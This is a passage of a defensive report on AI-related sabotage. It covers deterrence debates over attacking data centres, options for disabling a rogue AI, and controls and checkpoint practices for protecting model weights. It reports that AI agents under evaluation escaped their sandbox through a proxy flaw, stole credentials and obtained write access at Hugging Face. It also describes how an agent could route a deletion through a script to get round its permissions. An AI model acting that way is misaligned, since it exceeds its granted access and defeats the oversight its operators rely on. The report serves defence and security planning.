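A state planning sabotage has to consider how the victim would respond. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, in which case its threat to attack US data centres would not be credible. The US could make the threat even less credible by promising severe retaliation.

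Both sides of the debate rely on the same American threat. Hendrycks and Khoja treat it as evidence that deterrence works without precise limits, but it may also deter the attacks that MAIM depends on.

Critics at RAND, a US research institute, call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that its rivals would be defending themselves. They also argue that most of the danger comes from the race itself. Without agreed steps for escalation, a frightened government might go straight to a preventive war, perhaps on bad intelligence. If they are right, MAIM should be compared with a race that carries this risk, not with peace.

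Wildeford and Delaney think opinion would have to change a great deal before governments accepted attacks on data centres. Governments now see training an AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Malware can do more harm than the attacker intends, although it looks like the least dangerous weapon because it need not kill anyone and the attacker can deny using it. It can spread beyond its target, as NotPetya did when it reached Maersk. A data centre that trains an advanced model may also run services for banks or the armed forces, so its owner could mistake limited sabotage for the start of a wider attack.

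Secrecy can also weaken deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early attacks can warn a rival that it has gone too far, and that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack. But a victim that mistakes sabotage for a hardware fault gets no warning. To deter a rival, the attacker has to make it suspect sabotage, which means giving up some of the secrecy that made malware attractive.

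### Would the threat stop anyone?

A simple formula shows how reliable sabotage would have to be. Let *G* be what a state gains by racing successfully, compared with stopping, and *L* what it loses if a rival sabotages the project, again compared with stopping. If *s* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, racing pays on average when (1 − *s*) × *G* is greater than *s* × *L*. The threat therefore deters only if:

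s > G / (G + L)

Sabotage has to succeed more than half the time if the loss is as large as the gain, and more than 90% of the time if the gain is nine times the loss.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that halting would be about as bad for a state as being sabotaged, because it loses the programme either way. That would make *L* zero in the formula, so a state would be deterred only if sabotage were certain to happen. This objection probably goes too far, because a state that stopped racing could keep its data centres and ordinary AI services, which an attack might destroy. It would also avoid paying for bunkers and repairs.

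MIRI thinks *L* would still be too small compared with the prize of world dominance. The attacker could raise *L* by threatening cities, trade or the armed forces, but this would punish the rival as well as stop its project, and would be more likely to lead to war. MIRI acknowledges that leaders often avoid large risks even when the average result favours taking them, which would make deterrence easier. Fear of losing the race could make it harder.

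*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. A simplified game shows why it might be unstable. If a rival is sure to sabotage a race, racing is pointless, but if nobody races, the rival wastes money by keeping its saboteurs ready. Once they stand down, racing becomes worthwhile again. A game like this does have an equilibrium if the players can choose at random, but states would then sometimes race and sometimes attack, which would hardly be stable.

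Delaney estimates the odds that MAIM will happen, taking the US as the leader in AI and China as the rival:

- China expects a US superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power: about 70%.
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay US development by at least six months: about 60%.
- If both happen, the US backs down instead of risking a world war: about 60%.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. These are one person's judgements. If each were ten percentage points lower, the result would be 15%, and if each were ten points higher, about 39%. The second condition also leaves out the best outcome for supporters, in which the threat alone is enough and China never has to attack.

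Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to sabotage AI models at present, because AI isn't yet essential to making weapons, but could plausibly do so once it is. That fits the examples of Stuxnet and fast16, whose makers went to great trouble to interfere with nuclear programmes.

Some RAND researchers suggest other ways to reduce the danger. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr finds parts of the case for MAIM compelling but prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the US make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow anyone's progress.

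This is almost the reverse of MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. If a superintelligent AI would give its owner only a limited advantage, making the US more resilient seems safer than threatening its rivals. If the advantage would be overwhelming, resilience might not be enough, and Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a secret race between well-protected projects would cause panic.

### An AI outside human control

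MAIM assumes that the target has an owner who can be threatened. If an AI escaped its developers, people would have no government to bargain with, so they would have to shut it down by force.

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, November 2025) examines three ways to disable a hypothetical AI that has spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe: specialised software to fight the AI, a global internet shutdown, and electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions. Vermeer chose measures that one country could, in principle, take quickly on its own, and describes the work as preliminary.

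No such AI is known to exist. Vermeer told Vox, in *How to kill a rogue AI*, that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without working through them. He set out to work through them.

Before using any of these measures, a government would need to know who or what was attacking. If it mistook a foreign state's attack for a rogue AI's, or the reverse, it might do great damage to the wrong target. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to establish who or what was responsible, which could be difficult. Sysdig, for example, couldn't tell how closely a person had supervised the agent that tried to run ENCFORGE.

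### Software to hunt it or crowd it out

Vermeer considers two kinds of software. "Digital vermin" would spread through networks and compete with the rogue AI for computing power, leaving it too little to work with. A "hunter-killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and destroy them. Vox lists the options from least to most collateral damage and puts software first.

The digital vermin would be a type of worm. Worms can already overload networks, so the effect is realistic, but the vermin would also take computing power from hospitals, banks and the people trying to organise a response. A worm that could distinguish the rogue AI's programs from other programs would do less harm, but the AI could disguise its programs, and it might fix the weakness that let the worm in.

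The hunter-killer would need to be very capable itself to beat a very capable AI at breaking into computers, and its makers could lose control of it too. 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*, a Ukrainian news site's account of the Vox article, adds that the rogue AI might take over the hunter-killer and use it.

Either program would have to be almost perfectly thorough. If it destroyed 99.9% of the rogue AI's copies and the survivors doubled in number every day, they would be back to their original number in about ten days, since ten doublings multiply the number by 1,024. If it destroyed 99%, recovery would take about a week. The program would have to keep working until no copies were left, while the AI learned how to avoid it.

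Developers would also need to build and test the program before an emergency. Testing it on the open internet would be dangerous, but a test in a small laboratory wouldn't show how it would behave on millions of machines.

### Turning off the internet

A government could try to cut off a rogue AI by interfering with gateway protocols, the shared rules that the internet's separate networks use to tell each other where to send data. If this worked, the networks would lose contact with each other. According to 112.ua, a complete shutdown might be practically impossible because of the number of cables and the internet's built-in redundancy. Engineers added this redundancy so that communication would survive accidents and attacks, but it would also help a rogue AI stay connected.

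Even a complete internet shutdown wouldn't delete any copies of the AI, which would keep running wherever they had power and suitable machines. They couldn't spread or coordinate over the internet, which would give people time, but they could resume both once it came back unless someone had found and removed them first.

Shutting down the internet would cut off the payments, deliveries and emergency services that depend on it. It would also hinder the hunting software, which needs a network to reach its targets. The two options would work better in sequence than together, so a government would have to decide which to risk first.

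### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere sends down a pulse of energy that can damage power grids and electronics over a huge area. In 1962 a US test about 400 km above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,450 km away.

In the debate over MAIM, Delaney lists the same weapon as the most extreme step China could take against US projects, and suggests that a few explosions could set AI development back by years. An attack on a rival only has to ruin enough data centres and power lines to delay the work. That is much easier than destroying a rogue AI, which could survive on a few working machines in another country or in a shielded building.

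Governments already have nuclear weapons, so this option would need less new technology than the hunting software. But it would shut down the power that people need for water, food and medical care. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), a summary of Vermeer's paper, also mentions the risk of nuclear retaliation. A country that detected the launch might not believe the target was an AI, or might not care, since its own electronics would be damaged either way.

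Deep News reports that Vermeer found all three options unreliable, and that they faced severe practical barriers and could cause catastrophic collateral damage. Vox gives a milder assessment, calling the chances of success mixed. By either account, a government shouldn't count on destroying a rogue AI after it has spread.

### Copies protect an unwanted AI too

An offline backup of a model's weights can help anyone who holds it restore the model. A hospital could use one to recover from a wiper attack, and a state could use one to resume a project that its rivals had sabotaged. An escaped AI could also come back after a worldwide clean-up if it could make such copies or persuade people to make them.

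Running a copy is harder than storing one. The 2 TB of weights in a trillion-parameter model need at least 25 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each, not counting working memory. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 500 GB and needs at least seven of these accelerators. Most homes and offices don't have this kind of hardware. Vox notes that today's commercial models already run in several data centres, but the owners of those data centres can see unusual use of their machines and cut the power.

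Controlling the hardware is therefore more promising than trying to delete every file, and it fits MIRI's proposal to limit the concentration of chips. It would work less well against smaller models, or against an AI that could split its work efficiently among many ordinary computers. A rogue AI might also hide its work inside a legitimate customer's account.

A developer can make an AI model easier to delete by encrypting every stored copy and keeping control of the keys. Destroying the keys would then make all those copies useless at once, including any on forgotten drives. Running copies would have to be shut down separately, and any copies that someone had decrypted and taken elsewhere would still work. The keys also give attackers a new target, because anyone who can destroy them can disable the model as thoroughly as its owner can.

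## Keeping malware away from training and serving systems

To harm a model, malware must first reach the model's files, the machines that run it or an account that controls them. Owners of AI systems can make that access harder, mostly with controls that other companies have used for years. All of these controls take time or money, and attackers have already bypassed several of them.

### NIST's draft on AI data centres

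SP 800-239, a NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson, is the closest thing to an official guide. It divides a data centre into four zones and compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. NIST published the draft on 27 July 2026 and asked for comments by 25 September. Guo and Tomlinson say AI data centres still lack established standards of their own, and they offer the draft as groundwork for later guidelines.

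Many of the threats Guo and Tomlinson list come from the way AI data centres work. A data centre that sells AI services handles requests from many outside users and may fetch outside data to answer them. Several customers may share one accelerator. A training run spread over several sites depends on long-distance links that attackers can intercept. They also count AI agents as possible insiders, because agents act on their own.

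Attackers reportedly now exploit newly published flaws much sooner than before. The figure given for this, an average time that has "decreased by more than 1,000 since 2018", is unusable because it has no unit. But the trend is plausible, since attackers targeted one Langflow flaw within 20 hours of the advisory.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging who uses each dataset and model, and closely monitoring the gateway that receives requests. They favour zero trust, which means checking every request, even one from inside the network, on the assumption that an intruder may already be there. They also recommend hardware that verifies a machine's software before it starts, to defend against malicious firmware. They want a person to give final approval for critical actions.

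The draft is less useful against deliberate destruction. Its main example of a critical action is releasing the wrong model to customers, not deleting one. Its recovery advice covers broken accelerators and disks. One technique it suggests has the surviving machines recompute only the lost part of a training step, which works well when one machine fails but not when an intruder has erased the checkpoints and controls the surviving machines.

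An earlier NIST draft, the Cyber AI Profile, addresses destruction more directly. According to Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it calls for protected and regularly tested backups of critical AI assets. It also suggests giving AI systems their own identities and restricting the code that agents can run.

### Three break-ins at AI services

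In August 2026, Microsoft described intrusions into three AI services: a LiteLLM gateway, which passes requests to models; RAGFlow, which looks up documents for models; and Kestra, which runs automated workflows.

The attackers on the LiteLLM gateway collected the keys and passwords the running program held, then used its database password to copy more keys. They also installed a cryptocurrency miner and deleted rival miners' scheduled tasks. On RAGFlow, they changed the application to send them any new key a user entered. On Kestra, they probably used a flaw to skip the login, then ran their own commands as a workflow and mined cryptocurrency.

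Microsoft reported no destroyed models. Whether the attackers could have deleted one depends on what the stolen accounts allowed, which Microsoft doesn't say.

Microsoft advises operators to guard a gateway as they would a store of their most sensitive secrets, keep its management pages off the public internet and give each team its own key with a spending limit. The limit also helps keep the service available, because a thief who uses up a company's paid allowance can leave the company's own applications without a model.

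### Hugging Face: access without known tampering

Hugging Face runs a popular public site for sharing AI models and datasets, so tampering there could reach many users. In July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into its internal systems through the servers that process datasets, then used stolen credentials to move between clusters over a weekend. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that its own models had done this during an evaluation.

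Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications that users host on the site. The company also said it had verified that its own software packages were clean. The first statement is weaker, because the company could have found no evidence of tampering without checking every file.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises the company's later, more detailed timeline. The agents obtained write permissions, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in any software it had released. OpenAI thinks the agents were looking for solutions to the test they were taking. An intruder who wanted to destroy something might have done much more damage with the same access.

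The company closed the attacker's entry point, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff ran an openly available model on their own machines instead. An AI company that relies on its own models for such work would need a spare copy stored where the attack can't reach it.

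### Separate networks and accounts

A company can give research, training, serving and backup separate networks and administrator accounts. Malware on a researcher's laptop then can't connect directly to the machines that serve customers, and someone who steals a serving administrator's password can't use it to delete the backups. The backup system should be able to log in to the training system to collect copies, but no training account should be able to log in to the backup system.

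This slows ordinary work. Researchers have to move files through a controlled gateway, and engineers have to keep track of several accounts. If the gateway handles 1 GB/s, a 14 TB checkpoint takes almost four hours to transfer, compared with about 23 minutes at the 10 GB/s assumed earlier. A company that needs to move checkpoints often will be tempted to open a faster route around the gateway.

The separation fails wherever the systems still share something, such as a login service, a monitoring program or an administrator's laptop. Stryker's attackers needed only the service that managed all its devices. A company can look for such weak points by listing every account and program that can change more than one of the four systems.

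### Credentials that expire

A stolen password works until someone changes or cancels it, so an attacker could use a LiteLLM key 136 days after it leaked. A short-lived credential expires by itself, often within an hour. A program proves its identity to a central service, receives a temporary credential and requests another before the first expires. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials and narrow permissions as a lesson of the Hugging Face breach.

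But an automated attacker can do a lot in an hour. Dubach reports about 17,600 recorded actions over roughly four and a half days, an average of 163 an hour. TanStack's attackers succeeded with only a short-lived token. Malware that remains on a machine can also keep requesting new credentials in the program's name.

Everything else also comes to depend on the service that issues the credentials. If it fails, or an attacker deletes it, a training run may be unable to save its next checkpoint. The company therefore needs emergency access that doesn't rely on the service, such as a long-lived password that it keeps offline and guards carefully.

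### A second person for large deletions

With two-person approval, the storage system carries out one administrator's deletion request only after another confirms it. As with backup copies, the second account adds little protection if one break-in can reach both, for example through a service that manages both administrators' laptops. In October, LiteLLM's attackers used a second stolen token to pass an approval step.

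It is safer to require approval for any deletion of finished weights or recent checkpoints than only for deletions above a certain number of files. If approval were required only for deleting more than 100 files at a time, an attacker could delete 99 at a time, or just one of the 1,024 pieces of a large checkpoint, which might be enough to make the checkpoint unusable. The rule should also cover overwriting, because ransomware can ruin a file without deleting it.

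Training software regularly deletes old checkpoints to save space, and nobody can approve every one of those deletions by hand. A company could exempt the training account, but malware running under that account would have the same exemption. Another option is to keep deleted files recoverable for a week. If a run saves a 14 TB checkpoint every hour, this takes:

14 TB × 24 × 7 = 2,352 TB

At the earlier price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing that much costs about $47,000 a month. Keeping one checkpoint a day instead would cut the bill to about $2,000, but the company could lose up to a day of training.

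People are another weak point. Administrators who approve dozens of routine requests a day may stop reading them, and an attacker can submit a deletion request that describes the last good checkpoint as an old one. The request should show what would remain after the deletion, so that the second approver can see if nothing would be left.

### Waiting before installing a new version

Researchers caught several of the infected packages of 2024 and 2026 within hours. A company that waits three days before installing new versions would have avoided most of them without detecting the malware itself.

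| Infected release | Time available or undetected | Would a three-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | About 11 minutes | Yes |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Up to 20 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| Trivy, March 2026 | About 12 hours | Not for users of old version labels |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | About five weeks | No |

Trivy is an exception because the attackers redirected old version labels to new code. A rule that checks only the label's age would have allowed the new code. A company can avoid this by recording the fingerprint of the exact file it wants and rejecting any file that doesn't match.

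Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes, including those for flaws attackers are already using. Companies usually need an exception for urgent fixes, and an attacker can label a malicious release as urgent. The person who grants the exception should confirm the urgency with an independent source, not just the package's release notes.

Companies that wait three days before installing new releases benefit from others installing them sooner. If everyone waited, some attacks might take longer to come to light. Automated scanners would still examine new releases, but people who had installed the infected versions of LiteLLM and XZ noticed those attacks because their machines behaved oddly.

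### Building from an internal mirror

An internal mirror is a company's own store of approved packages. Staff check a version, copy it into the mirror and record its fingerprint. Build machines can install software only from the mirror, so an infected release on the public registry has no effect until someone approves it. Builds can also continue if the registry goes offline or a maintainer deletes a package.

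Staff have to maintain the package mirror, because large AI programs depend on hundreds of packages, many of which change often. A neglected mirror keeps supplying old versions with known flaws, and developers will complain if they have to wait for new packages. The mirror also doesn't protect against a malicious package that staff have already approved, as they might well have approved the backdoored version of XZ. It would supply that package to every build that uses it.

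Many companies use a proxy instead of a fixed mirror. The proxy fetches packages from the internet when someone requests them, which takes less work but requires an internet connection. OpenAI's evaluation machines had no direct access to the internet, and according to Dubach, the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy. A fixed mirror can work offline if staff fill it from a separate machine, which would have removed that route.

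### Containers that can't control their host

Like ENCFORGE's operator, the Kestra intruders found a Docker socket exposed inside a container. They used it to read passwords in other containers' settings. System operators should keep the socket out of any container that doesn't need it.

Some build and workflow tools need to create containers. A company can put these tools on separate machines that hold nothing valuable, or use versions that run without administrator rights. The first option requires more hardware, and the second takes more effort to set up and may not support every feature.

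Even with the socket removed, a program can escape a container through a flaw in the core of the operating system, which all containers on a machine share. Containers for AI work also need access to the accelerator's driver, the type of software that GPUBreach exploited. Virtual machines separate programs better because each runs its own operating system, but they use more memory and can make it harder to share an accelerator. Companies should probably reserve them for the code they trust least.

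### Permissions for agents

A company can instruct an agent not to delete model weights, or give it an account without permission to delete them. Dubach argues that only limits outside the model can enforce a boundary. Prompt injection, for example, may cause an agent to ignore its instructions, but it doesn't change the account's permissions.

A research agent might be allowed to read one dataset, write to its own folder and start jobs up to a fixed spending limit, with no access to backups and no power to change permissions. The drawback is that the agent will often have to stop and ask for help. If staff get tired of these interruptions and give the agent a broad account, it becomes as dangerous as an administrator whom strangers can influence by email.

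Narrow permissions can also combine to give an agent broad access. Suppose an agent can't delete weights but can edit a script that deletes unneeded files every night. It could add the weights to the script's list of files to delete, and the more powerful account that runs the script would delete them. Reviewing the agent's own permissions wouldn't reveal this, so the company also has to check what other accounts do with the files the agent can change.

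ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not contain a misbehaving agent with access to several connected services. Responders also have to revoke its credentials on those services. This is much quicker if each agent has its own accounts and the company keeps a list of them.

### CrowdStrike and staged updates

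On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines. Its Falcon program detects malware from deep inside the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike sent out a small file of new detection settings that made Falcon try to read a 21st input value from a list of only 20. Falcon tried to read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

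CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again each time they restarted. Staff had to repair large numbers of them by hand, and airlines, banks and hospitals lost service. Some customers had chosen to run an older version of Falcon in case a new one had faults, but that setting didn't apply to the detection files, which went to everyone at once.

With staged updates, a supplier sends a change to a few machines first and continues only if they keep working. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those 8.5 million machines and stopped when they crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000. Detection files were sent quickly to respond to new malware, and staging slows that response. But even an hour's delay would have been enough here, since the machines failed almost at once.

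Operators of large training runs should try an update on spare machines first, then update the rest between runs. A run on 16,000 accelerators, with eight in each machine, uses 2,000 machines. If an operator updates 1% of them during the run and those 20 crash, the other 1,980 may have to stop as well.

Releasing updates in stages is much less reliable against an attacker than against a mistake, because a wiper can wait until the update has reached every machine, or run only on machines in a certain country. Security programs like Falcon are also part of a company's control plane, because whoever controls their updates can change every machine that runs them. An operator could use different security programs on its main and backup systems, so that one bad update doesn't disable both.

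### Power, cooling and server controllers

Guo and Tomlinson leave power and cooling to a separate project. The computers that control this equipment belong to what engineers call operational technology. A simple calculation shows how quickly a cooling failure could matter. Suppose that a rack of servers draws 100 kW and contains 500 kg of material, and that it takes 0.5 kJ to warm each kilogram by 1°C. Without cooling, the rack's temperature rises by:

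100 / (500 × 0.5) = 0.4°C per second

The rack would be 30°C hotter after 75 seconds, and the chips would heat up faster than the rack as a whole. Accelerators normally slow down or switch off before the heat destroys them, so overheating would probably interrupt the service and erase any training progress since the last checkpoint. Permanent damage is more likely if the attacker can also interfere with those protections.

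The controllers need their own network and passwords. The Polish wind and solar farms showed the risk of leaving default passwords in place. A thermostat that cuts the power without software gives extra protection. Many older controllers don't support modern login methods, and staff may be unable to update them without stopping the cooling. Outside contractors often maintain them over remote connections, which attackers can exploit.

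ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* describes new guidance for national security and defence systems, though the guidance isn't specific to data centres. NIST is also considering more advice on building automation, according to *NIST Seeks Public Comments on OT Cybersecurity Guide Update* (Jamison, 2026).

Servers usually have a small management processor, which administrators use to restart the machine or change its firmware when the operating system isn't running. An intruder who controls these processors could switch off a whole cluster or install malicious firmware on it. Operators should keep the processors on a separate network that only a few people can use. But staff need that network to repair broken machines, so someone with access has to be available at any hour.

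### Preventing theft and preventing destruction

A company can protect its weights well against theft and still lose them to a wiper. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a review of existing standards by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, lists the theft of weights separately from sabotage during training, and the two require partly different defences.

Limiting how much data can leave a data centre each day slows the theft of model weights but does not stop someone from deleting them. If the gateway lets out no more than 10 GB a day, copying out 2 TB of weights takes at least 200 days. Guo and Tomlinson mention such limits for high-security sites. An attacker who wants to delete the weights only has to get a short command in.

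Blocking unapproved outbound connections, as Microsoft recommends, also gives some protection against destruction, because malware often has to download its payload or wait for instructions. But a wiper that arrives complete doesn't need to do either, and SANDWORM_MODE's wiper was designed to run when the malware lost its connections.

| Measure | Against theft of weights | Against destruction |
|---|---|---|
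| Limits on outbound traffic | Slow down copying | Little effect, except on malware that needs a connection |
| Encrypting stored weights | Makes stolen files useless without the key | No effect; losing the key also destroys the weights |
| Confidential computing (hardware that hides running programs from the machine's operator) | Protects weights in use | Little effect, since the operator can still switch off the machine |
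| Approval before deletion | No effect | Stops one stolen account from deleting everything |
| Read-only accounts | Little effect, since reading is enough to copy | Prevent deletion and changes |
| Separate networks and accounts | Reduce what a thief can reach | Reduce what a wiper can reach |

Extra copies protect against destruction but increase the risk of theft. If a thief has an independent 1% chance of reaching each copy, the chance of reaching at least one of three is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Encrypting the backup copies and storing the keys elsewhere reduces this risk. If a model's weights are already public, theft hardly matters, and its operator can spend the whole security budget on keeping the service running and the files intact.

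### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires some AI developers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model and its physical infrastructure. It covers general-purpose models with what the Act calls systemic risk, and the Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For the largest Llama 3 model, trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, that gives:

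6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The Act doesn't define "adequate". The introductory text on this duty mentions leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, but covers destruction only through a general reference to cyberattacks. A regulator could still reasonably conclude that a developer with one unprotected copy of its weights had failed to meet the duty. The mention of physical infrastructure also gives regulators a basis for asking about power and cooling. Most companies that only use someone else's model fall outside Article 55.

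In the US, SP 800-239 is voluntary. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that earlier NIST guidance has become compulsory for many government contractors, and that the same could happen to SP 800-239. It also finds that the draft emphasises the duties of data centre operators more than those of customers and model owners. An operator can guard the cooling system and separate the networks, but the model's owner often decides which accounts can delete the weights.

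## Restoring a model and proving it intact

When these defences fail, the owner of a damaged model needs an older copy that the attacker hasn't touched. Companies that train large models already go back to saved copies several times a day because machines break. This works well after an accident, when the failure is obvious, but much less well after sabotage that is hard to notice.

### How often to save

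Meta had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 accelerators, or about one every 3.1 hours. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), staff had to intervene significantly only three times because software handled the rest, and the cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

A developer who saves checkpoints too rarely loses a lot of work in each failure, and one who saves too often spends too much time saving. Let δ be the time a save takes, *T* the interval between saves and *M* the average time between failures. A failure strikes halfway between two saves on average, so the share of time lost is roughly:

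δ/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the Young-Daly rule:

*T* = √(2δ*M*)

For Llama 3, *M* was about 186 minutes. If each save stopped training for one minute (an illustrative figure), the best interval between saves would be √(2 × 1 × 186) ≈ 19 minutes. Saving and repeated work would take about 10% of the time, not counting restarts. Meta lost less time than that, so its saves probably stopped training for less than a minute. With a ten-second save, the best interval would be about 8 minutes and the loss about 4%.

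Developers still use the rule. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same formula for Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model that its developers saved every 48 minutes. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, also uses it to set the interval between saves.

Missing the best interval wastes fairly little time. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a cluster of 504 accelerators where a training session ended abnormally about every 56 hours and a save took about 18 seconds. For those figures, the rule gives a best interval of 45 minutes. For most of the run the team saved every 134 minutes and lost 2.2% of its time, compared with about 1.3% at the best interval.

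The rule does not hold for the largest clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a cluster of that size fails every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole cluster takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves only 44% of the time for training. *SPARe* (2026) points out that a different formula applies when restarts cause most of the delay.

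Meta solved this by dividing the cluster into groups that each hold the whole model. When a machine fails, its group copies the current state from a healthy group while the other groups carry on. In a test with 98,000 accelerators, this cut the delay to three minutes and raised useful time to 80%. Meta still writes a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, but needs it only when the whole system must restart.

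### When every checkpoint is corrupt

The Young-Daly rule assumes that developers notice a failure immediately. If an attacker alters a model unnoticed, every later checkpoint saves the altered version. Copying from a neighbouring group doesn't help either, because the neighbour may have the same altered weights.

*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) proves that slow detection barely changes the best interval between saves, because each error adds the same extra delay however often the developer saves. Slow detection does mean that the developer needs to keep older checkpoints.

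*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests saving every 5 to 10 minutes, keeping the last three checkpoints and deleting the rest. That is sensible for recovering from a broken machine, but the oldest copy is never more than about half an hour old. If storage holds a fixed number of checkpoints, saving more often shortens the period they cover. Ten hourly checkpoints cover less than half a day, while ten daily ones cover more than a week.

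A team has to keep checkpoints for longer than the dwell time, the time between a compromise and its discovery. Suppose sabotage starts on 1 March and the team discovers it 21 days later, on 22 March. If the team deletes checkpoints after 14 days, its oldest remaining checkpoint dates from 8 March and contains a week of sabotage, so the team has no clean copy to restore.

On 16,384 accelerators at $2 an hour each, the 21 days cost:

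16,384 × 24 × 21 × $2 ≈ $16.5 million

The team loses this money even if it has a perfect copy from the end of February. Without one, it has to start over. If the run was 60 days old when the team discovered the sabotage, the loss rises to about $47 million.

Storage is cheap by comparison. At 14 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of the largest Llama 3 model is about 5.7 TB. Keeping one a day for 90 days takes about 510 TB and costs about $10,200 a month at the price used earlier of $0.02 per gigabyte. A developer could keep every checkpoint for two days, one a day for three months and one a week for the whole run.

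Some teams already keep far more than three checkpoints. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports saving 360 checkpoints of a model with 65 billion parameters. Storage use on Lablup's cluster grew by about 510 TB while the team saved 523 checkpoints of about 1.3 TB each. That increase is enough to hold roughly 390 checkpoints, so the team seems to have kept most of them.

If sabotage goes undetected for 21 days on average, and the delays follow the exponential distribution that engineers often use for failures, the chance that no clean checkpoint remains when it is found is about 51% if checkpoints are kept for 14 days, 24% for 30 days and 1.4% for 90 days. But unlike a failing chip, a saboteur can deliberately wait until the clean checkpoints are deleted, so keeping weekly copies from the whole run is safer.

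### Working out when the damage began

Developers can easily tell when crude tampering happened because they record the loss, a measure of the model's error, at each checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne note that adding random noise to the weights makes the loss jump. A team can then restore the last checkpoint from before the jump.

Experience with faulty chips suggests that less obvious damage takes longer to trace. Silent corruption caused six of Llama 3's interruptions, and according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while training Gemini. On a later Meta run with about 32,000 accelerators, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines, but the investigations took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. The team found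 the faulty machine by working out which one had held those weights, but a careful attacker would avoid such a large change.

*A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015), a paper on scientific computing, warns that after a silent error it is often impossible to know which checkpoint is valid. A team with a test that can detect the damage can find the last undamaged checkpoint by testing the middle one, discarding the half that can't contain the start of the damage, and repeating. For 90 daily checkpoints, this takes at most seven tests. The search works only if the damage persists in later checkpoints, but further training might partly repair it.

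Another approach is to check the model just before each save. Aupy and colleagues show that the latest checkpoint is then always safe to use, as long as the check catches every error. That assumption is reasonable for some hardware faults, but an attacker who knows the check can look for changes that pass it.

### The order of recovery

After an attack, a team should work in this order:

1. **Isolate.** Cut the training, storage and backup systems off from the attacker and from each other. Switch off the automatic deletion of old checkpoints straight away, because the last clean one might expire during the investigation.
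2. **Choose a restore point from before the compromise.** The date when the attacker first got in is safer than the date of the first known damage.
3. **Rebuild the machines from trusted sources.** This includes the firmware, where Guo and Tomlinson warn that malware can survive a new disk.
4. **Verify the files.** Compare the checkpoint, training data and code with fingerprints stored on another system.
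5. **Replay the training** from the restore point, and repeat parts of it on separate hardware.
6. **Compare evaluations** with the scores that the model got at the same stage before the attack.

Operators have to rebuild an infected machine before verifying a model on it, because a checking program running there can give the wrong answer. The fast16 malware changed programs as they loaded and left the files on disk intact, so a check of those files would have found no changes. Loading a clean checkpoint onto an infected machine could also ruin the checkpoint.

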